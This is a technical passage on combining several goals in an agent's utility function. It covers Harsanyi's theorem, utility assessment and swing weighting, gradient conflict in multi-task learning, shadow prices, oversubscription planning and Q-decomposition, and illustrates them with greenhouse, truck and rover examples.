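*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the result for two people who receive fruit, and the same steps work for harvest and water. Let each goal's utility run from 0 to 1 over its range, and let U be 0 for no harvest with an empty tank and 1 for 400 kilograms with a full tank. We want to find U for a harvest of 300 kilograms, which has a utility of 0.75, and 400 litres of water, which has a utility of 0.4.

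A matched gamble gives an even chance of a 300-kilogram harvest with 400 litres in the tank, or of no harvest and an empty tank. A crossed gamble gives an even chance of 300 kilograms with an empty tank, or of 400 litres with no harvest. Both gambles offer the same chance of 300 kilograms and the same chance of 400 litres, so they are equally good for each goal and must be equally good overall. With U(0, 0) set to zero, it follows that U(300, 400) = U(300, 0) + U(0, 400).

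Next, a harvest utility of 0.75 means that 300 kilograms for certain is exactly as good for the harvest goal as a 75% chance of 400 kilograms and a 25% chance of none. If the tank is empty in every case, the two also tie for the water goal. They therefore tie overall, and U(300, 0) = 0.75·U(400, 0). In the same way, U(0, 400) is 0.4 times the utility of a full tank with no harvest. Writing w1 for U(400, 0) and w2 for U(0, 1000) gives

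U(300, 400) = 0.75·w1 + 0.4·w2.

As in the original sum, each weight is the gain from a goal's worst level to its best.

When each goal concerns a single parameter, Harsanyi's premises imply additive independence, because gambles that give each parameter the same marginal probabilities have the same expected utility for every goal. But the theorem also allows a goal's utility to depend on several parameters. For example, the utility of keeping the plants free of disease could depend on temperature and humidity together. U would then still be a sum over goals, but no longer over parameters.

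Pitis points out that the weights must be the same in every situation. An agent that meets the premises cannot give water a larger weight in a drought, although a litre can still be worth more when the tank is low if the partial utility for water is steep there. Pareto indifference alone doesn't ensure that the weights are positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get positive weights from the stronger premise that one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

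The derivation also assumes that some outcomes combine a good level for one goal with the worst level for another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's original proof needed this assumption, that Resnik noticed it in 1983, and that Harsanyi stated it only in 1992. They consider it harmless in ethics, where merely possible situations count. An owner can likewise imagine a full harvest with an empty tank. But if the price per kilogram is fixed and all the fruit is sold, a large harvest with no revenue is impossible. Without the assumption, the weighted sum still exists, but its weights may not be unique. For example, if kilograms and revenue are both scaled from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.6 on kilograms gives the same U as 0.3 on kilograms and 0.3 on revenue.

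Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis notes that it fails for people who each rely on their own beliefs. A single agent with one set of beliefs meets this assumption, so in this respect the theorem applies better to an agent's goals than to a group of people.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes a long-running objection from Amartya Sen and John Weymark that Harsanyi added up utilities derived from choices between gambles and gave no reason to equate them with well-being. She replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. In practice, a designer needs terms that are functions whose expected values rank gambles. If someone scores a half-full tank at 0.5 because it looks halfway between empty and full, the theorem does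 not justify adding that score to the others.

### Agents that care about balance

An agent that wants its goals to advance together may reject Pareto indifference, even though the condition seems mild. Whether it does depends on what kind of balance it wants among its goals.

An agent can dislike very low levels of success on any goal and still have a utility that is a sum over its goals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have five units of well-being each with one in which one person has ten and the other has none. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, total utility is 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. An agent with similarly curved partial utilities prefers moderate success on both goals to full success on one and none on the other, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

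Suppose an agent's utility for an outcome is the lower of its two partial utilities, U = min(u1, u2). An even chance of full success on both goals or failure on both has an expected utility of 0.5. An even chance of success on the first goal alone or on the second alone has an expected utility of 0. Each goal has the same chance of success in both gambles, so each goal's ranking is indifferent between them, yet the agent strongly prefers the gamble in which the goals succeed together. This preference is consistent with maximising expected utility, so the premise that fails is Pareto indifference. The agent values joint success, which neither goal's ranking reflects. A designer could add joint success as a further goal, but its utility would depend on both parameters, so the total would still not be a sum of functions of single parameters.

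A third agent takes the minimum at a different point, after working out the expected utility of each goal, and maximises that minimum. Success on only one goal, whichever it is, is worth 0 to this agent. If it tosses a coin to decide which goal to pursue, each goal has an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss is worth 0.5. This agent respects Pareto indifference but does not maximise expected utility, which would value the toss at 0 because both of its outcomes are worth 0. When the choice is between people, the coin toss can be defended. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond as a critic who rejected the expected-utility axioms for society's ranking. He argued that a lottery can be fair when only one person can have the good. This reason has little force for one agent's goals, because the tank is not wronged if the owner always favours the tomatoes.

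Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, give conditions that rule out such an agent without assuming expected utility. They write each prospect as a table with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world. The overall ranking must respect each person's ranking of prospects and judge outcomes the same way in every state. It must also respect *statewise dominance*, the rule that improving the outcome in one state, with the rest unchanged, improves the whole prospect. Together with continuity and some conditions on which prospects are possible, these requirements imply both expected utility and the weighted sum. The coin-tossing agent violates these conditions because it rates the toss above pursuing the first goal for certain, even though it considers neither of the toss's possible outcomes better.

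A similar restriction applies to programs that learn from rewards. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a reinforcement learner with several reward functions. A rule ranks the learner's policies, or ways of choosing actions, by the expected total of each reward. They prove that a single reward function can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards also does. Their result differs from Harsanyi's because it covers infinitely many possible histories and considers only the gambles that some policy can produce. No single reward function can reproduce the rule of maximising the worst-served goal, unless the same goal is the worst served under every policy. The same is true of maximising one goal subject to a minimum on another, outside special cases such as a minimum that every policy meets. For example, a greenhouse owner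 who wants as many tomatoes as possible, provided the average amount of water left is at least 300 litres, cannot express this ranking of policies as a weighted sum of rewards for tomatoes and water.

Time creates a further difficulty. Pitis imagines an agent that chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play goal, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work goal, and each day of delay reduces its value by only a tenth. The sum of the two goals gives these totals:

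| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, one more day of play scores higher under the same sum, and the agent ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that when goals may discount the future at different rates, no way of combining them can always satisfy Harsanyi's premises and also keep the agent's preference about tomorrow's action the same once tomorrow comes. If all goals share one discount rate, the conflict disappears. If they don't, he lets the rewards depend on what the agent has already done, which requires one extra number per goal.

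### Assessing the partial utilities

Once an analyst has given the worst and best levels of a parameter utilities of 0 and 1, gambles determine the levels in between.

For the harvest, the analyst holds the tank half full and the battery half charged, and asks the owner what certain harvest would be as good as an even chance of 400 kilograms or none. If the owner answers 150 kilograms, that harvest has a partial utility of 0.5. The analyst then asks the same question about an even chance of 150 kilograms or none, and about an even chance of 150 or 400 kilograms. The owner's answers have partial utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. A smooth curve through these points is usually enough. This owner's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the owner dislikes risk to the harvest. A straight line would have put 150 kilograms at 0.375.

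As a first check, the analyst can repeat one of these questions with the tank nearly empty. If the owner answers 110 kilograms instead of 150, the owner's attitude to harvest risk depends on the water level, and no sum will fit the answers.

### Checking independence

An unchanged answer shows only that utility independence may hold, and the health-and-wealth agent also meets that condition. So the analyst needs to have the owner compare a matched gamble with a crossed one. For example, the matched gamble could give an even chance of a full harvest with a full tank or no harvest with an empty tank, and the crossed gamble an even chance of a full harvest with an empty tank or no harvest with a full tank. If the owner clearly prefers one, the analyst needs a form other than a sum, such as one with products.

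Testing every pair of levels would take far too long, but a theorem in Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) shortens the work. With three or more parameters, the utility function is either a sum or a particular form with products if one parameter is utility independent of the rest and each pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest. With two parameters, the same result holds if each is utility independent of the other.

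A single test pair then settles which form is right. With two parameters, the formula that Haddawy and Hanks used for goals and resources becomes

U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + (1 − k1 − k2)·u1·u2.

The expected utility of the matched gamble between the best and worst levels is 1/2, and that of the crossed gamble is (k1 + k2)/2. The owner is indifferent between them only if k1 + k2 = 1, which is exactly when the product term disappears.

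### Setting the weights

The analyst asks the owner to imagine every parameter at its worst, with no harvest, an empty tank and a flat battery, and to choose the one they would most like to raise to its best level. If the owner chooses the harvest, that change, called a *swing*, gets 100 points. The owner then judges the other swings against it. Filling the tank gets 50 points if the owner is indifferent between a full tank for certain and an even chance of a full harvest or no improvement, with everything else at its worst. If charging the battery gets 17 points, dividing each score by the total of 167 gives weights of about 0.6 for the harvest, 0.3 for the tank and 0.1 for the battery.

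Dividing by the total forces the weights to add up to 1 even if the owner's preferences are not additive. To avoid this, the analyst can assess each weight separately. The analyst asks the owner to compare a full harvest for certain, with the other parameters at their worst, with a gamble that puts all parameters at their best with probability p and all at their worst otherwise. The harvest's weight is the value of p at which the owner is indifferent. The analyst then does the same for water and energy. Keeney explains that weights assessed separately add up to 1 if the utility function is a sum and to some other total if it has the form with products. For the agent that cares about health and wealth, the weights would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 is the additional value of having both.

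A weight has no meaning without a stated range, and keeping the same weight when the range changes can reverse a choice. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for a harvest between 0 and 400 kilograms and 0.3 for water between 0 and 1,000 litres, with straight-line partial utilities. Two plans use the same energy, so energy can be left out of the comparison. The first ends with 340 kilograms and 300 litres and scores 0.60, and the second ends with 300 kilograms and 400 litres and scores 0.57. An analyst then notices that every plan leaves between 300 and 400 litres, and rescales the partial utility of water to run from 0 to 1 over that range. The weight for water should fall to 0.03, because the new range is a tenth as wide. If the analyst keeps it at 0.3, reasoning that water is as important as before, each litre counts ten times as much, and the first plan now loses by 0.51 to 0.75.

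Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts unfamiliar with the theory make the mistake of setting weights by importance alone. The British government's guidance for appraising public projects, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats swing weighting as the critical element of the method because it accounts for how far apart the best and worst options are on each criterion. Asking people about swings removes the ambiguity about ranges, but their answers can still be biased.

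One case reported by Keeney suggests that people without technical training can answer such questions. He interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for the blood bank at Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. He asked about her preferences over two quantities, the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have in stock and the percentage of blood that went unused past its legal limit of 21 days. Keeney confirmed that each was utility independent of the other and built a utility function that, in his own judgment, represented her preferences reasonably well.

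A stricter check is to compare the finished function with choices that were not used to build it. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem assessed utility functions for 20 US Air Force pilots, covering cloud ceiling, visibility and the fuel left at landing. Each pilot then chose the preferable landing situation in each of 40 pairs, and the researchers judged that the choices agreed satisfactorily with the functions. Those functions were more general than a sum, but an analyst can test a sum in the same way. Keeney adds that the simple forms may be good approximations even where their conditions do not hold exactly, and that an analyst can fit separate functions to separate regions of the parameters.

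## One action that affects several goals at once

Preferential and additive independence are conditions on how an agent ranks outcomes and gambles. Neither mentions actions, which matter to the agent only through the outcomes they lead to. If x(a) is the outcome of action a, the sum evaluates the action as

U(x(a)) = w1·u1(x1(a)) + ... + wn·un(xn(a)).

The formula is the same whether an action changes one parameter or all of them, and it counts every effect once. A designer can therefore keep using the sum even if most actions in the greenhouse have side effects.

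Shared effects rule out optimising the terms separately, with one controller for the harvest and another for the water, even though they are separate terms in the sum.

### Choosing for one goal at a time

Suppose rain is on the way and the greenhouse program has three options. The table shows how much each option changes the weighted harvest and water terms, in points, where one point is a hundredth of a unit of U.

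| Action | Harvest | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate heavily from the tank | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Irrigate lightly and collect rainwater | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Collect rainwater and leave the plants dry | −8 | 10 | 2 |

A controller that maximizes only the harvest term irrigates heavily, and one that maximizes only the water term leaves the plants dry. Each of these choices is worth 2 points, while light irrigation, which neither controller would choose, is worth 11. Letting the controllers take turns doesn't help, because each turn is worth 2 points. Light irrigation remains the best option if the owner doubles the weight of either goal.

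The best harvest score and the best water score add up to 20, which no action achieves. In general,

max over a of [u1(a) + u2(a)] ≤ max over a of u1(a) + max over a of u2(a),

and the two sides are equal only when a single action is best for both goals. Adding up each goal's best score therefore gives an upper limit on what the agent can achieve. A planner can use such a limit to discard options that cannot beat a plan it already has, but an owner who reads it as a forecast will be disappointed.

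The remedy is to add first and choose afterwards. Separate programs can still calculate the terms, as long as each one supplies a score for every action and not just its favourite. (Over many time steps this becomes harder, because the score of an action now depends on how the agent will choose later.)

### Adding up the scores of actions

Another shortcut is to score each action separately and add up the scores in a plan. This can fail even with a single goal. Suppose a parameter x starts at 0, its partial utility is √x, and each of two actions adds 1 to x. Either action alone raises the partial utility from 0 to 1, so each scores 1. Together they raise it to √2, about 1.41, but their scores add up to 2.

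The terms of a sum over parameters can be nonlinear, in which case the value of an action depends on the level the parameter has already reached. Suppose a term is √x, x starts at 0, and two irrigations each raise it by 1. Whichever irrigation is counted first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0.41, so the contribution of each is undefined until an order is chosen. If the term were x² instead, each irrigation would be worth 1 alone and the two would be worth 4 together. Neither case is a value interaction between goals, since only one parameter is involved.

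A sum over actions is correct if the actions' effects on each parameter add up and each partial utility is a straight line over the range those effects cover. It is nearly correct if the effects are small enough that the curve is almost straight over that range. Starting from x = 100, one unit adds 0.0499 to √x and two units add 0.0995, close to the 0.0998 we get by counting the one-unit gain twice. In the greenhouse, the effects themselves may not add up, because a second 200 litres of water on wet soil produces fewer tomatoes than the first.

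### Gradients as a measure of shared effects

Many actions are matters of degree, such as how many litres to irrigate or how many hours to draw the shades. Call these quantities *action variables*. The *gradient* of partial utility i, written gi, lists how fast that partial utility rises per unit of each action variable. If the agent takes a small step of size ε along gi, which is the direction in which goal i improves fastest, partial utility j changes by approximately

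ε·(gi·gj),

where gi·gj is the product of the two gradients: multiply the rates for each action variable and add up the results. If the product is positive, a small step for goal i also helps goal j. If it is negative, the step harms goal j. If it is zero, the step leaves goal j unchanged to a first approximation, so the two goals are orthogonal locally. The product is the same in either order, so if the best small step for the harvest harms the water goal, the best small step for water harms the harvest.

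The size and even the sign of the dot product of two goals' gradients depend on the units of the action variables. Suppose that on a hot day an extra hour of shade adds 2 points to the harvest term and, by slowing evaporation, 1 point to the water term. An extra 100 litres of irrigation adds 1 point to the harvest term and subtracts 1 from the water term. With shade in hours and irrigation in hundreds of litres, the gradients are (2, 1) for the harvest and (1, −1) for water. Their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so the goals appear to agree. If the designer measures irrigation in units of 200 litres instead, the gradients become (2, 2) and (1, −2). The dot product is then 2 − 4 = −2, so the same goals appear to conflict.

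The sign changes because a step along the harvest gradient is a different action in each set of units. In the original units, the step combines two hours of shade with 100 litres, which raises the water term by 1 point. In the new units, it combines two hours of shade with 400 litres, which lowers the water term by 2 points. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is a popular measure because it does not depend on how large the utilities are, though it still depends on the units used for actions.

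The problem does not arise under a stronger condition, that each action variable affects only one of the goals. For example, irrigation might affect only the harvest, while a separate pump only refills the tank from a well. Then at least one of the two rates is zero for every variable, the product is zero in any units, and large steps are as harmless as small ones. A product of zero does not guarantee that the stronger condition holds. The gradients (2, 1) and (1, −2) have a product of zero although both variables affect both goals. Their effects cancel along one particular direction and would no longer cancel in other units.

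Machine-learning researchers use gradient products to study neural networks trained on several objectives at once. The action variables are the network's adjustable numbers, often millions of them. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a paper on predicting molecular properties, gives the usual interpretation that a positive cosine indicates that two tasks share mechanisms, a negative one that they compete, and one near zero that they are independent. But this interpretation is reliable only if both gradients are computed from the same molecules. As the researchers reduced the number of molecules the tasks shared, the cosines became worse at predicting how the tasks were related. Likewise, if we compare the harvest gradient on a hot day with the water gradient on a cool one, the result reflects the difference in weather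 more than the relationship between the goals.

*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) averages the products over all pairs of objectives. It warns that an average near zero may come from nearly orthogonal gradients, small gradients, or large positive and negative products that cancel, so it also records the negative products separately.

This dependence on units affects training. Adam, a very common training procedure, divides the step for each adjustable number by a running measure of that number's recent gradients, which amounts to changing its units. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rescaling can turn a step that would have improved an objective into one that makes it worse, and constructs a two-task example in which this happens.

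### Conflict under a sum

A negative product is less of a concern for an agent that maximises the sum than for a controller that pursues one goal. With the weights included in the partial utilities, the gradient of U is G = g1 + ... + gn, and a small step εG changes the total by ε·(G·G), which is never negative. So if the step lowers one partial utility, the others together rise by at least as much. On the hot day, the two gradients add up to (3, 0), so the program should draw the shades for longer and leave the irrigation as it is. The answer is the same if irrigation is measured in units of 200 litres.

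We should expect conflict even at the best action. If two goals share their action variables and the best setting lies inside the permitted range, their gradients sum to zero there, so g2 = −g1. Their product is then negative unless both are zero. A program that has found the best compromise will therefore show as much conflict as one that is stuck.

This may help explain why gradient conflict has been a poor predictor of how well networks learn. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that the count did not correlate well with performance. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared minimising the sum of the losses with specialised procedures, most of which need a separate gradient for each task. Minimising the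 sum did as well or better when combined with standard techniques for stabilising training.

Robotics provides some evidence on the other side. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, trained simulated robots with a reward that is a sum of terms. Some terms reward the task, such as running forward, and others, called regularisers, discourage wasteful or unnatural movement. When the gradient r of a regulariser has a negative product with the gradient t of a task term, their method replaces r with

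r − [(r·t)/(t·t)]·t,

which removes the part of r that works against the task. For instance, if t = (2, 0) and r = (−1, 1), r becomes (0, 1), and the robot's combined step changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1). On 13 benchmark tasks the method improved on the standard one by an average of 4.6%, and it tended to help more where the measured conflict was greater. On a quadcopter task with little conflict, the two did about equally well.

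Where the sum is at its maximum and r = −t, the method removes r and keeps t, so the robot moves away from the maximum in favour of the task. In effect, the designer has given the task terms priority over the regularisers. The designer may have wanted this all along, in which case the original weights were wrong. Munn and colleagues also observe that as they added objectives, the standard learner tended to settle on behaviour that served a single term. Part of the gain may therefore come from escaping such poor solutions, which result from the difficulty of finding the maximum rather than from a fault in the sum.

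### A shared budget

An agent with a separate action variable for each goal can optimise the goals separately only if it can set each variable independently of the others. A shared budget prevents this even when no action has side effects.

Suppose the greenhouse has a bed of tomatoes and a bed of peppers, and the owner has 10 units of fertiliser. With r1 units on the tomatoes and r2 on the peppers, the total utility is 2√r1 + √r2. Fertiliser on one bed does not affect the other, so the product of the gradients is zero everywhere. Yet a controller that managed only one bed would use all 10 units on it. Two such controllers would together need 20 units to produce a total utility of 9.49, which the owner cannot achieve with 10.

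At the best division, a little more fertiliser must add the same utility on either bed, since otherwise the owner could gain by moving some across. The extra utility per unit is 1/√r1 for the tomatoes and 1/(2√r2) for the peppers. Setting these equal gives r1 = 4·r2, and since there are 10 units of fertiliser, r1 = 8 and r2 = 2. This division gives a total utility of 7.07, compared with 6.71 for an equal split.

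At this division, the extra utility per unit is 1/√8, or about 0.354, on both beds. If the owner subtracts this amount from each controller's utility for every unit it uses, the controllers can work separately again. The tomato controller maximises 2√r1 − 0.354·r1 and chooses 8 units. The pepper controller maximises √r2 − 0.354·r2 and chooses 2. Neither needs any information about the other bed, because the deduction already accounts for the utility that a unit would add there. Economists call this amount a *shadow price*. It is also approximately what the owner would gain from an eleventh unit of fertiliser, which would raise the best total from 7.07 to 7.42.

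The owner can find the price by trial and error, raising it when the controllers request too much fertiliser and lowering it when they request too little. At a price of 0.5, they request 4 units and 1 unit, which leaves half the fertiliser unused, so the price is too high. At 0.25, they request 16 and 4, twice what there is, so the price is too low. Repeating these adjustments leads to a price of 0.354.

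Penalties on resource use can also correct for side effects. In the earlier irrigation example, using 200 litres reduced the water and energy terms by a total of 0.07. A harvest controller that subtracts this amount from the harvest gain of each such irrigation will irrigate early in the season, when the gain is 0.12, but not late, when it is 0.045. These are the same choices that maximize the full sum. A fixed penalty per litre is exact here because the partial utility of water is linear. If the last few hundred litres were worth more than the rest, the penalty per litre would have to rise as the tank emptied.

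The fertiliser example works because the owner can divide the fertiliser finely and each additional unit on a bed is worth less than the one before. With all-or-nothing goals, there may be no suitable price. Suppose a technician has 10 hours for repairs. One repair takes 6 hours and is worth 9, and two others take 5 hours each and are worth 7 each. The technician should do the two shorter repairs, which are worth 14 in total. But the long repair is worth 1.5 per hour and the short ones 1.4, so at any hourly price low enough to make the short repairs worthwhile, the long one is worthwhile too, and all three would take 16 hours.

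When a budget is too small to achieve some goals together, an owner may want to know how much more is needed. In a thesis on explaining plans to users, Eifler explains why two sets of goals conflict by finding the smallest relaxations of a resource or time limit that remove the conflict. Here, the smallest relaxation would be six more hours.

### Goal utilities minus action costs

Planning researchers build such prices into the problem itself. In *partial satisfaction planning*, goals are *soft*, which means that the planner may leave some of them unmet. Each goal g has a utility ug, each action a has a cost ca, and the planner looks for the plan with the greatest *net benefit*, the total utility of the goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions:

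maximise Σ ug (over the goals achieved) − Σ ca (over the actions in the plan).

Van den Briel (2004) gave an early treatment of this model in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*. The model is a special case of the weighted sum in which each goal is a yes-or-no parameter with weight ug, and the costs represent time, fuel and other resources whose partial utilities are linear.

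The model contains a sum over goals and a sum over actions, but in general it cannot be rewritten as a sum of separate net benefits for each goal, because one action may serve several goals. Benton (2012), in *Partial Satisfaction Planning*, calls this a *cost dependency*. Achieving two goals together may cost less than achieving them separately, because their plans share actions, or more, because the actions interfere. Goals interact only in this way in the basic model. Benton treats goals whose utilities depend on one another as an extension.

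*Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) gives the example of a truck that starts at location A with three packages. It can deliver one package each to locations B, C, D and E, and the deliveries are worth 50, 100, 300 and 100 respectively. Driving from A to B costs 40, so that delivery alone has a net benefit of 10. Driving directly from A to E costs 120, so that delivery alone loses 20. Yet the best plan is to skip B and drive from A to C, then to D, then to E. The drive to C costs 90, so that delivery has a net benefit of only 10 by itself, but from C the truck can reach D for another 200 and earn 300.

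A similar difficulty arises when a resource is limited but has no price. Smith's *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* describes a Mars rover with 8 units of energy. Driving to the first rock takes 4 units, taking a sample there takes 3, and taking a picture takes 1. Driving to a second rock takes 4 units from the starting point or 2 from the first rock, and taking a picture there takes 1. A planner that calculates the energy needed for each goal separately counts a drive from the starting point for every goal.

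| Goals | Sum of separate costs | Cost of one joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and picture at the first rock | 7 + 5 = 12 | 8 |
| Pictures at both rocks | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 |
| All three | 7 + 5 + 5 = 17 | 11 |

When the resources needed for each goal are estimated separately, the rover appears able to achieve only one goal, but it can achieve two. Separate estimates would have been adequate for a satellite that can point at any target using few resources. Smith notes that a planner can get a reasonable schedule for such satellites by going through the observations in order of priority and adding each one that still fits. That method fails for the rover because the resources a goal requires depend on where the rover has just been.

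Smith's solution is to represent the shared energy use explicitly. The planner builds a map of rocks and experiments, with the energy needed to get from each to the next, and looks for the most valuable route within the energy budget. This is the *orienteering problem*, a relative of the travelling salesman problem. The map covers only the interactions the designer puts into it. If an instrument takes a lot of energy to warm up but little to keep warm, using it at several rocks in succession saves energy, and the planner needs two copies of the map to represent this, one with the instrument on and one with it off. Sampling and photographing a rock both require the rover to extend its arm, so doing them together also saves energy, and a map of locations alone leaves out that saving too.

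Benton and colleagues distinguish two similar kinds of problem by why goals are left unmet. The rover doesn't have enough energy to achieve all its goals. A planner that maximises net benefit may leave out a goal it could achieve, because the goal is not worth the cost.

### Deciding which goals to pursue

Since goal utilities add up in the net-benefit model, a planner doesn't need special machinery for soft goals. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, turn every soft goal into a requirement that the planner can meet in two ways at the end of the plan. If the plan has achieved the goal, it can collect it for free. If not, it can forgo the goal at a cost equal to the goal's utility. The cost of the new plan is then

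cost of the actions + total utility of the goals forgone,

which equals the total utility of all goals minus the net benefit. The total utility of all goals is a constant, so the cheapest plan is also the one with the greatest net benefit. In tests on 110 problems, an ordinary cost-minimising planner working on the converted versions found the best plan in nearly nine cases out of ten, almost three times as often as the most successful planner with built-in soft goals.

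The conversion preserves the cost dependencies because it counts each action's cost once, however many goals the action serves. Benton and colleagues had earlier found that a planner that handled soft goals directly did better than a version that converted them to costs. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result to a poor method of estimating costs, which led the planner to forgo every goal, and to a conversion that gave it more plans to search than necessary.

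Many planners instead choose a set of goals first and then look for a low-cost plan to achieve them. This makes the search easier, but the planner must estimate what each set of goals will cost, and the set it chooses may be impossible to achieve. In the truck example, a planner that selects all four deliveries will fail because there are only three packages. Benton and colleagues' planner therefore reconsiders, at each point in its search, which goals are worth pursuing.

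The usual way to estimate costs is to find a *relaxed plan*, one for a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. There, a truck that has driven from A to B is still at A as well. *Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning* (García Olaya, Riddle and Barley, 2025) points out that relaxed plans often underestimate the real cost, so the planner selects more goals than it can achieve within its cost limit. Using real plans to estimate costs gave better plans at first, but the advantage shrank when the planner had more time to improve its plan. Relaxed plans thus err in the opposite direction from Smith's separate costs, which overestimate the cost of the rover's goals.

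Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, study what to do when the budget is cut after a plan is complete. In space operations, for example, engineers may prefer to drop steps from a command sequence they have already checked rather than send a new one. The reduced plan must keep as much goal utility as the new budget allows, and actions may be deleted but not added or reordered. Deleting the actions for the least valuable goal may not work, because other goals may rely on them.

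They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. In the cases their proof relies on, each goal has its own action, whose cost equals the goal's utility, and no action serves two goals. A budget and indivisible goals are therefore enough to make the choice hard in the worst case, even without shared effects.

In experiments by Del Toro and colleagues, shared effects made one of the methods perform worse. They set budgets at 25%, 50% and 75% of the original cost of 266 plans. With half an hour per problem, a leading planner for limited budgets solved 169, 156 and 154 of the 266 problems, respectively. It solved all 20 problems about parking cars at every budget, but at most one of the 17 about transporting goods. The researchers attribute such failures to long plans, many goals and tight coupling between goals. When they wrote the problem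 as linear equations and inequalities over yes-or-no variables, a general-purpose solver solved all 266 at each budget.

Planning time can be a shared resource too. If a plan must start by a certain time, every second the program spends looking for a way to achieve more goals brings it closer to missing that deadline. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Planning with Soft Goals (Extended Abstract)*, present a planner that takes into account how likely it is to find a plan for a set of goals in time. For each partial plan, it keeps separate estimates for different sets of soft goals, because the same beginning may lead quickly to a plan that achieves a few goals or slowly to one that achieves many.

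Coles and colleagues' planner penalizes a plan by the utility of the goals it leaves unmet. In one example, it has time to complete only one of two partial plans. The safe one is certain to lead to a plan with a penalty of 15. The risky one has an even chance of leading to a plan with a penalty of 5 or to no plan. If having no plan carries a penalty of 100, the risky option has an expected penalty of 52.5, so the safe one is better. If the planner already has a plan with a penalty of 20 to fall back on, the risky option's expected penalty drops to 12.5 and it becomes the better choice. Coles and colleagues list six test problems on which their planner and an earlier one gave different results. Theirs left more goals unmet on one problem and fewer on the other five, including a satellite problem on which the earlier planner left an average of 11.6 goals unmet and theirs left none.

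## Learning agents that handle each goal separately

A reinforcement learner, unlike a planner, has to learn how good its actions are from the numerical *reward* that follows each one. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because the learner multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1.

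A designer with several goals can write the reward as a sum, r = r1 + ... + rn, where each term includes its weight. The designer can then train one learner on the total or a separate learner on each term. In the greenhouse, a learner for the water goal might need to know the tank level and the weather but not the size of the fruit, so it would have far fewer states to learn about. The program still has only one set of valves and heaters, so it has to use the separate estimates to choose a single action.

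### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give each term of the reward to a subagent with its own learning process. In each state, every subagent sends a central arbitrator its estimated value for every possible action. A single recommendation from each subagent would not be enough, because the best compromise may be an action that none of them ranks first (like light irrigation in the earlier example with rain on the way). The arbitrator adds up the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Each subagent then updates its estimates using only its own reward.

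For a fixed policy π, the sum is exact:

Qπ(s, a) = Q1π(s, a) + ... + Qnπ(s, a).

For a fixed policy, the expected value of the sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the goals share effects or are correlated. But a learning agent changes its policy as its estimates improve, and the sum can be wrong if the subagents make different assumptions about what the agent will do later.

Suppose an agent with two goals can go left or right, and future points are not discounted. Going right gives each goal 7 points. Going left leads to a second state, where the agent can gain 10 points for either goal but not both. If each goal's subagent estimates the most that goal could gain, both subagents give left a value of 10, because each estimate treats the agent as certain to choose that subagent's goal in the second state.

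| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Sum | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Left, if each subagent assumes it will choose next | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Left, if both evaluate what the agent really does next | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When each goal is scored under its own assumptions about what the agent will do later, the agent goes left and gets 10 points when it could have had 14. The goals' best scores add up to more than the agent can get in total, because they depend on conflicting choices. The same problem arises when an agent chooses actions for one goal at a time, but here the conflict is over future choices.

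Two standard learning rules lead to these different estimates. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, subagent i receives the reward ri, and the new state is s′. Under *Q-learning*, the subagent moves its estimate Qi(s, a) part of the way towards

ri + γ · max over a′ of Qi(s′, a′).

Under *Sarsa*, it moves the estimate towards

ri + γ · Qi(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning works well for a learner that controls the agent alone, because that learner will make the next choice itself. A subagent has no such control. Russell and Zimdars report that Sarsa subagents reach the best policy for the total reward and that Q-learning subagents do not.

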